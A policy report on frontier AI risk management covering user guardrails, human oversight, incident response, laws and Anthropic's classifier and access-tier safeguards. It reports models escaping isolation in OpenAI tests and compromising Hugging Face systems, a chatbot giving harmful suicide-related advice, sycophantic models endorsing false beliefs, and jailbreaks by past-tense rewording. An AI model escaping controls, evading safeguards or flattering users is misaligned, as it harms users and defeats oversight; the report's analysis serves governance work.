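# Human Oversight, Incident Response and User Guardrails in Frontier AI Risk Management

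## What a frontier AI risk management plan is and where the three safeguards act

A frontier AI risk management plan is a document in which a company that builds very capable AI models explains how it will identify the ways those models could cause serious harm, how much of that risk it will accept, and how it will keep the risk below that level. Aviation and nuclear power have used similar plans for decades. AI companies began publishing theirs in 2023, usually as "safety frameworks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025.

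Regulators and researchers often expect such a plan to contain three safeguards. User guardrails limit what people can obtain from a model, or protect the people who use it. Human oversight lets a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system. Incident response is the prepared procedure for detecting, containing, correcting and learning from failures.

### Models, systems and the people around them

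The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI when better ones arrive. "General-purpose" is the more important part of this definition. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses the term for systems that can do, or adapt to, a range of distinct tasks, including some they weren't specifically trained for. This excludes narrow AI, such as software that only classifies images or only recognises voices.

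A model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input into an output. To make it a useful product, developers combine it with other software, such as standing instructions, a chat window, filters, a log of what happened, and sometimes a web browser or a command line. The model and this software together form an AI system. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps.

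The distinction between a model and the system around it matters because the same model can be nearly harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, a model that can only write about a database cannot delete it unless the system also gives it a password and a command line. The UK government therefore suggested new risk assessments when a model gains access to tools. Many safeguards are also part of the system rather than the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an approach that treats the model as one component and enforces safety through the monitors, controls and guardrails around it. Those surrounding safeguards no longer apply when someone downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and runs it on their own machines.

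The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, is the company that trains a model and offers it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work or builds it into its service, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "deployer" only for organisations that serve models or AI applications to end users. One company can be both developer and deployer, and a customer that further trains a bought model on its own data is also partly a developer.

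### The five steps, and the risk that remains

Most accounts of risk management describe the same work but divide it into different steps. Ziosi and colleagues use five, adapted from the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A developer about to release a coding agent, for example, could follow these steps.

1. In planning, the developer states what the agent is for, who will use it, where the system begins and ends, and how much risk is acceptable.
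2. In identification, it looks for the ways things could go wrong. A user might steal passwords with the agent, or the agent might delete files nobody asked it to touch. Lists of known harms help, and so do red teams, people who attack the system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
3. In analysis, it estimates how probable each of these events is and how bad it would be.
4. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the limit from the planning step and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
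5. In mitigation, it adds measures that make the harm less likely or less severe, then goes back to analysis and evaluation.

The loop ends when the risk is acceptable. If no available measure makes the risk acceptable, the developer should hold back the release, or withdraw the model if it is already released.

Other industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 plane-years. The paper found no AI developer that had set its risk tolerance in this way at the time. As an example of what a developer could set, it gives a ceiling of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Developers mostly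 use capability thresholds, which require certain protections if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Capability is only a proxy for risk, though, because the harm also depends on who wants to do the dangerous thing and what obstacles they face.

Risk managers call the level of risk before any mitigation inherent risk, and the level that remains afterwards residual risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a month ask the coding agent for help with a crime. A guardrail blocks 950 of the requests, and human reviewers stop 40 of the remaining 50, so ten succeed. The guardrail lets through 5% of the requests and the reviewers let through 20% of those, so 1% of all the requests succeed.

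The multiplication is only safe if the two safeguards fail independently, and they may well not. A theft disguised well enough to fool an automated filter is probably also more likely to fool a tired reviewer. If the reviewers catch 15 of the 50 instead of 40, the residual risk is three and a half times the plan's estimate. Bengio and colleagues call the layering of safeguards defence-in-depth, and they include independence between the layers in their definition.

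Many developers now report a third quantity, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as a human expert, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company compares its model with the latest one on the market, each release can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising.

Safety engineers also rank mitigations by how much they trust them. They put products that are safe by design first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings and instructions last, because a built-in property tends to last, whereas guards can break and people can ignore instructions. All three safeguards rank below safe design. The closest equivalent to safe design in AI is filtering the training data so that a model never learns a dangerous skill. Early evidence for this approach is mixed, as it seems to work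 better for complex scientific knowledge than for simple tendencies such as toxic language.

### One request, from guardrail to incident response

An employee might tell a coding agent with access to the company's servers to write and run a program that copies customers' passwords. A classifier, a smaller automated model that judges whether a request is harmful, could read the message before the agent does and block it. This is the easiest point to stop the theft because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

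Now suppose the employee calls the job a security test, and the classifier lets it through. The agent writes the program, but the deployer has set the system to pause and ask a person for approval before the agent opens the customer database. The overseer sees what the program would do, refuses approval and ends the run.

If the overseer is busy and clicks "approve" instead, the program runs and sends the passwords outside the company. Incident response is then the only safeguard left. Someone notices the unusual traffic, cuts off the agent's access, suspends the employee's account, resets the passwords and tells the customers. Afterwards, the company works out why the classifier and the overseer both missed the problem, and changes both.

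Risk managers use a bowtie diagram to show where safeguards act. The harmful event is in the middle, with measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit its consequences on the right. Guardrails and oversight belong mostly on the left, and incident response belongs on the right. The two sides overlap, since a reviewer may catch an action halfway through, and suspending an account both ends one incident and prevents the next.

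Unlike the example, some failures don't begin with a person asking for something harmful. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models broke out of the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to test their full abilities. In a case like this, there is no harmful user request for a filter to block, so the developer has to rely on oversight and incident response.

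Risk management also starts before release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, warns that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for mandatory safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

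### Two meanings of "user guardrails"

In the password example, the user is the threat and the victims are other people. User guardrails in this sense are limits on users, such as rules about permitted uses, identity checks, classifiers and account bans. Writers also use the phrase for measures that protect users from being harmed by the system.

The second sense covers some of the gravest recorded cases. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, his conversations with ChatGPT turned out to contain harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide by the model, spread over months and many separate chats. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case to show that harm can build up across interactions, while developers test many of their controls on short ones. Standard benchmarks can also miss harmful behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained to sound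 warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

In this report, "user guardrails" covers both measures that stop users from misusing a model and measures that protect users from harm. A plan can be strong on one and barely address the other. For example, a developer that screens every message for weapons questions may still have no way to notice that a lonely user is getting worse week by week.

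### Why standards for narrow AI fit badly

Standards bodies wrote the main AI risk management standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, largely before general-purpose models became widespread, and with narrow systems in mind. Planning under these standards starts from the intended use. This works for software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, because its maker can name the user and the input, and can count how often the software misses a tumour or reports one that is not there. Nobody can list the users, inputs and errors of a coding agent in the same way. One user may be fixing a school timetable with it while another writes malware, and the two requests can look much alike.

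An open-ended list of uses also makes the later steps harder. Testers cannot try every use or phrasing, and researchers have bypassed safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Frameworks for anticipating misuse exist but are immature, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Responsibility also becomes unclear when a developer sells a model to a firm that retrains it and sells the result to another firm, which adds tools. There is no standard method for recording who in that chain depends on whom, or who is responsible for each safeguard.

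The older discipline is still useful. Campos and colleagues complain that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks mostly without drawing on the risk management literature, and so left out basic parts of it, such as a defined risk tolerance and a systematic search for risks. This is nearly the opposite of the previous complaint, but the two are compatible. The order of the steps carries over to general-purpose models well enough, but their developers cannot finish planning before the other steps begin.

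### Whether requiring the safeguards reduces risk

Legislators who might require these safeguards face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for proof leaves people unprotected in the meantime. California's 2025 frontier AI law tries to address this dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

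The case for requirements rests mainly on incentives. Developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and much of the harm falls on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. A company that delays a release for more testing can lose business to a less careful rival, and holding all developers to the same requirement removes some of that disadvantage. Mandatory disclosure would also produce some of the evidence that is now missing.

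Sceptics can accept that the safeguards are useful and still worry that a legal duty to have one will only produce a document about it. Documentation does not reduce risk by itself, and a monitor only helps if its alarms lead someone to act in time. Ziosi and colleagues also warn of a false sense of safety, particularly from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. False confidence is worse than useless paperwork because a developer that believes its reviewers will catch whatever the filter misses may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

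Neither side has much data yet. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that current practices reduce risk in the real world, partly because so few incidents are on record, and in February 2026 they judged it too early to assess the new laws. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is a reason to doubt voluntary promises but doesn't show that compulsory rules work.

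Campos and colleagues propose pairing each measure of danger with a measure of control. If an agent can complete a given set of hacking tasks, the safeguards that contain it must succeed at a stated rate, and development stops until they do. A requirement that reviewers stop a stated share of harmful actions planted by testers would be much harder to meet than a general requirement for human oversight, which a company can satisfy by giving somebody the job title. Figures can also make a guess look precise, so someone outside the company has to be able to check them. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it released a model.

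## Which laws and frameworks require each safeguard

No law in the EU or the United States requires every frontier developer to have all three safeguards. From December 2027, EU law will require human oversight for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. The laws written for frontier models mostly require companies to manage severe risks, publish how they do so and report serious failures. South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to naming all three safeguards, though it applies them to two different kinds of AI system.

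The table compares these laws with three voluntary instruments: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. "Required" means anyone who has to follow the instrument must have the safeguard. "Indirect" means the instrument imposes a broader duty, such as reducing risk, which a company could meet with this safeguard or another. "Encouraged" means the instrument recommends the safeguard or offers it as an example.

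| Instrument | Who must comply | Applies from | User guardrails | Human oversight | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Indirect | Required | Required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Indirect | Absent | Required |
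| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign it | Published 10 July 2025 | Encouraged | Absent | Required |
| EU AI Act, new bans on sexual material | Mainly providers of AI systems that can generate it | 2 December 2026 | Required | Absent | Required in part (correcting misuse) |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2026 | Indirect | Absent | Required |
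| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Indirect | Absent | Required |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Indirect | Absent | Required |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of high-impact AI, and of AI trained with very large computing power | 22 January 2026 | Required for high-impact AI | Required for high-impact AI | Required above the computing threshold |
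| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Nobody (voluntary) | January 2023; profile July 2024 | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | December 2023 | Indirect | Encouraged | Encouraged |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves a use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so. The provider must also manage the risks of foreseeable misuse, which could lead it to add user guardrails, but the high-risk rules do not prescribe any.

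These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force, six days before the first were due. It moved the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duty to report serious incidents is in another chapter of the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it can hardly operate before the rules that define those systems apply.

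The European Commission proposed the regulation. According to the regulation's recitals, the delay was needed because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply, the national authorities, and the arrangements for checking systems before sale were all late. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

The regulation also weakened a duty that affects the oversight of all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems will remain. For other systems, a company can comply by offering training, even if the person who approves an agent's actions learns little from it.

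The delay widens a gap in the Act, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, on hiring software, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gives companies a reason to release the riskiest systems early, since those face the most obligations.

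The final text, which came three months after that article, has the same gap. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit on the market, the exemption covers all systems of the same type and model. For example, a vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell more copies to new customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

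How many systems stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. A hiring tool that runs on another company's frontier model will probably have to switch models within a few years, as developers retire old ones, and regulators could treat the switch as a change of design. A vendor that owns its model and never updates it would find it easier to stay exempt. This gives vendors a reason to avoid updates, even though updates are how companies fix faults.

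### Systemic-risk models in the EU

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. The Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

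Providers of systemic-risk models have the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires providers to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack. The article does not specify which mitigations are enough.

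The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides much of that detail. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate their compliance in some other way. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it.

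The Safety and Security chapter requires mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model's safeguards fail. Its examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. These are all user guardrails, but a signatory may choose other measures if they keep the risk acceptable.

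The chapter sets firmer requirements for incidents. Signatories must investigate what caused a serious incident, report it, and make executives responsible for managing the response. A serious incident, or even a near miss, can also require the company to reassess its safety framework or revise the report that justified releasing the model.

The chapter gives much less attention to human oversight as a safeguard. It lists the level of human oversight, and a model's ability to evade it, among the things that can affect risk. Loss of control is also one of four risks that every signatory must assess. But no measure requires that a person approve an agent's actions or be able to stop the agent. The "systemic risk oversight" that the chapter requires is supervision of the company's risk management by a board committee or similar body.

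### EU bans that depend on guardrails

The Omnibus added the clearest guardrail duty in EU law. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual material of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems intended for this purpose. They also cover other systems, such as general image generators, that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

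EU legislators listed possible safeguards in the regulation's recitals, including refusal training, prompt and output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. They considered safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The assessment should account for people who try to get around the safeguards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the penalty can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

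Soares reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil liberties group, objected that earlier drafts did not explain what made a safeguard effective. The final recital is more specific but still sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently reduce". The bans show that legislators can require guardrails without specifying the technology, at least when they can describe the forbidden output precisely. That would be harder for help with a cyberattack, because defenders and attackers may use the same code.

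### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with closely matching definitions. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear intentionally coordinated.

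California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, secures its models and responds to "critical safety incidents". It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The company largely decides what the framework says on each topic.

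SB 53 deals with user guardrails mainly through disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, but the law does not prescribe what those restrictions should be. Its risk rules cover only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. They do not cover the harm that long conversations with a chatbot may do to one vulnerable teenager.

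The definition of catastrophic risk can include a cyberattack by a model if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same wording. However, neither law states a duty to provide human oversight of a model's actions or lists it among the topics that a framework must cover.

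A company can still create such a duty for itself. If its framework promises that a person will approve certain actions by an agent, California law requires the company to keep that promise and forbids materially misleading statements about whether it has done so. The company can withdraw the promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but it may also discourage companies from making precise ones.

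New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. The act gives a new state office the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York could therefore add detail without passing another law. The office will sit within the Department of Financial Services and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

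Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor's payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed from the RAISE Act during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

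The Illinois audit checks a company against its own standards, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose framework never mentions a human reviewer. The audit would still expose a company that promises reviewers but does not employ them, a failure that would not be evident from the published framework alone. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departures from the law.

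The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves others to judge them. The comparison suggests a weakness in the approach, because an investor who dislikes a disclosure can sell the shares, but a potential victim of an AI-assisted attack has no similar way out. State penalties are also modest for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

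### South Korea and the voluntary standards

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines requirements that European and American laws keep separate. One article covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Operators of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, a plan to protect users, and human management and supervision. Another article covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by government decree. Operators of these systems must reduce risks throughout each system's life and be ready to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

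A frontier developer in South Korea must have incident response if its model meets the computing threshold, but it must provide user protection and human supervision only if its product is high-impact. A coding agent, for example, might meet the threshold without being high-impact. "User protection" covers guardrails that keep users safe from the system, while stopping users from harming other people falls under the broader duty to manage risk. The largest fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any.

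NIST's framework is more complete but is not legally binding on its own. It advises organisations to define and document human oversight, be able to switch a system off, and plan how to respond to and recover from incidents. Its generative AI profile suggests further actions for chatbots and similar systems, including content filters and rules on acceptable use. No regulator checks whether companies follow these suggestions.

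ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how organisations manage their AI work, and outside auditors can certify that they meet it. Its controls include a plan for telling users about incidents, and an organisation must justify any control it leaves out. The guidance on responsible use includes human oversight. A certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether a particular guardrail or reviewer works.

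Voluntary standards can become binding indirectly. California and Illinois require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer that commits in its published framework to NIST's advice on human oversight would then have to follow that advice.

### Federal proposals

The United States has no comparable federal statute for frontier models. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Proposed legislation includes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, and a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress.

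Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. This would give the government little power to intervene before release, because evidence of imminent danger may appear only once people are using the model. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

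California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also included comparable independent audits. These provisions let a company follow one set of rules instead of two, but they would not preserve the Illinois audit requirement if Congress chose to override it.

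### Why human oversight attaches to systems

Human oversight depends heavily on where and how people use AI. A bank can decide which employee reviews a loan recommendation and how long the review should take, but the company that trained the underlying model may not know the bank is using it. The high-risk rules therefore require the provider to build in the means of oversight and the deployer to supply the people. Frontier-model laws regulate the model's developer, which is better placed to test the model's capabilities and explain how it manages them.

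This division leaves out some powerful agents. Writing code is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the coding agent that copies customers' passwords would not qualify on that basis. The theft would probably be too small to count as a catastrophe under the state laws. The developer may have to reduce large-scale cyber risks and report serious incidents, but none of the EU or US rules described here would necessarily require a person to approve the agent's access to the database.

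The gap matters more as developers sell complete products. A company that trains a model, runs the agent and designs its approval screen cannot easily claim that someone else is responsible for oversight. The European Union partly recognised this in the Omnibus, which gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The change affects who enforces the Act but does not make every such system high-risk.

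### Whether models should inherit the high-risk requirements

Extending the high-risk requirements to frontier models would remove an advantage that current rules give general tools. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must eventually design it for human oversight. A general agent may be able to rank applicants just as well, and exposes them to much the same danger, but its provider can exclude high-risk uses in its terms. Under the Omnibus, a provider that clearly rules out converting its system into a high-risk one need not help a customer who converts it anyway.

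A common minimum would also make companies easier to compare. Under the state laws, one company's framework can describe trained reviewers with authority to stop an agent while another's relies entirely on automated filters, and both may comply. If a regulator required every agent to have a stop control, it could test that control without first having to interpret the company's own framework.

The main objection is that the high-risk requirements, like the older standards for narrow AI, assume a known use. Reviewers could not train for every task a general-purpose model might perform, and no workforce could read all its answers. A legal duty to oversee everything would probably lead reviewers to quickly approve things they do not understand. The developer of an open-weight model could not stop the copies that other people run.

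The EU's own delay is another reason for caution about extending the high-risk rules to general-purpose models now. Legislators postponed the rules because the standards and authorities for comparatively narrow systems were not ready. Including general-purpose models would add harder cases before anyone has seen how the rules work in easier ones. Detailed requirements could also lock in today's methods. The Code of Practice tries to avoid this by recognising alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

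These objections are much stronger against a duty to review every output than against a duty to make agents controllable. A developer can provide a stop control, an action log and a way to require approval before risky steps without knowing every future use. Deployers could then decide who uses these controls and when. When a developer runs agents inside its own company, as OpenAI did in the tests that compromised Hugging Face, it would also have to provide the people to operate the controls.

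EU law already contains a limited version of this arrangement. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the system's provider. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The duty arises only when a customer builds a high-risk system, so it would not help a company whose ordinary coding agent cannot be reliably stopped.

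## How user guardrails work, from usage rules to account bans

A security tester hired by a company and a thief might both ask a frontier model, in the same words, to find a flaw in the software behind the company's login page and write a program that uses the flaw to get in. No single guardrail can reliably tell the two apart, so developers use several together. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found measures against misuse in all twelve company policies it covered, but conditions for calling off a release in only nine.

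A user's request is subject first to the usage policy, then to any check on who may use the model, and then to the model's trained refusals and the classifiers around it. If the request passes all of these, the developer may still notice a pattern in the account's behaviour and can then suspend the user or contact the police.

### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what users agree not to do. It turns the developer's view of the dangers into rules that users, reviewers and the people who train the model can all apply. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warns that people who break or circumvent the company's rules and safeguards may lose access, which gives any later ban a stated basis.

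A usage policy does not prevent misuse by itself, since someone who intends misuse can accept the terms and then ignore them. It may also omit dangers that nobody foresaw, which is likely because few organisations list misuse scenarios systematically. Some rules also depend on facts the developer cannot see. For example, a policy can allow security tests that a system's owner has authorised, but the developer cannot tell from the text of a request whether the owner agreed.

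### Access checks and vetted tiers

In an access check, a provider uses evidence about a person or organisation to decide which version of a product they may use. *Identity verification on Claude* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this. The user shows a physical, government-issued photo ID to an outside firm, Persona, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who applies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for these checks only in some cases, such as when a user wants certain capabilities.

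Vetting can give users access to a less restricted model. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic launched both in June 2026 and kept the arrangement for version 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It relaxes the safeguards by subject, so a vetted biologist who uses Mythos still faces the restrictions on hacking.

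Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security work has had three tiers since October 2026. In the table below, an exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
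| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

The security tester in the example wants an exploit, so they need Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation. A company's in-house team must confirm, among other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for the highest tier. Some acts are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

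Identity checks establish who somebody is but not what they intend. An employee of an accredited firm could still use the model to harm someone, and someone else could steal that employee's account. Anthropic requires stronger sign-in methods and frequent replacement of access keys, which make stolen accounts less useful, but it mostly relies on applicants' own word that they have these controls. The checks also exclude some people with good reasons to want access. A freelance researcher cannot apply for Red Team Access, and in September 2026 Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* limited Mythos to a set of US organisations while the company negotiated wider access.

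Developers rarely have an ID for every user, so OpenAI predicts whether someone is under 18. A wrong prediction can give an adult the stricter answers meant for teenagers, or leave a teenager without any of that protection.

### Refusals trained into the model

Developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests. Because the model takes in the whole conversation and can answer, partly answer or refuse, it can make finer distinctions than a simple filter. For example, it might explain how a type of login flaw works but decline to attack a named hospital.

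The model usually cannot check what users tell it, so a thief can claim to be an authorised tester. Users can also get around the training with wordings it did not cover, such as the past-tense requests that have defeated safety training before.

Trained refusals are also a poor way to create two tiers of access. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable and Mythos come out of the same training. Both therefore have whatever refusals that training produced, and most of the difference between them has to come from software around the model, chiefly classifiers.

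### Classifiers, the safety margin and the fallback

Classifiers can flag the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revises a classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates allowed from restricted content, and ask experts to comment on it. They produce training examples from the rules, retrain the classifier on those examples, and test whether it still catches harmful requests while letting more harmless ones through.

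In biology, harmful requests are often hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that sharply lower blood pressure. A classifier that blocks every question about toxins would obstruct research like this, so it has to allow some of them without helping a poisoner.

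Anthropic handles the uncertainty by deliberately blocking some requests it believes are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the company restored the model after a suspension, calls this a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and harmful requests usually score above 50. The developer could block only requests that score above 50, but it blocks everything above 20. The requests between 20 and 50 are the safety margin. Most of them are harmless, but the developer blocks them all to stop the few that are harmful.

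The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If disguising a harmful request lowers its score from 60 to 40, the request is still above the cut-off of 20, and the attacker needs a much better disguise to get below it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

When Fable's classifiers detect a restricted topic, the system sends the request to a weaker model, one of Anthropic's Opus models, instead of refusing it, and tells the user. At launch the restricted topics were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. A student who asks about cell division may then get a slightly worse answer instead of none, which makes it much easier to tolerate classifiers broad enough to catch some harmless requests. Anthropic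 reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

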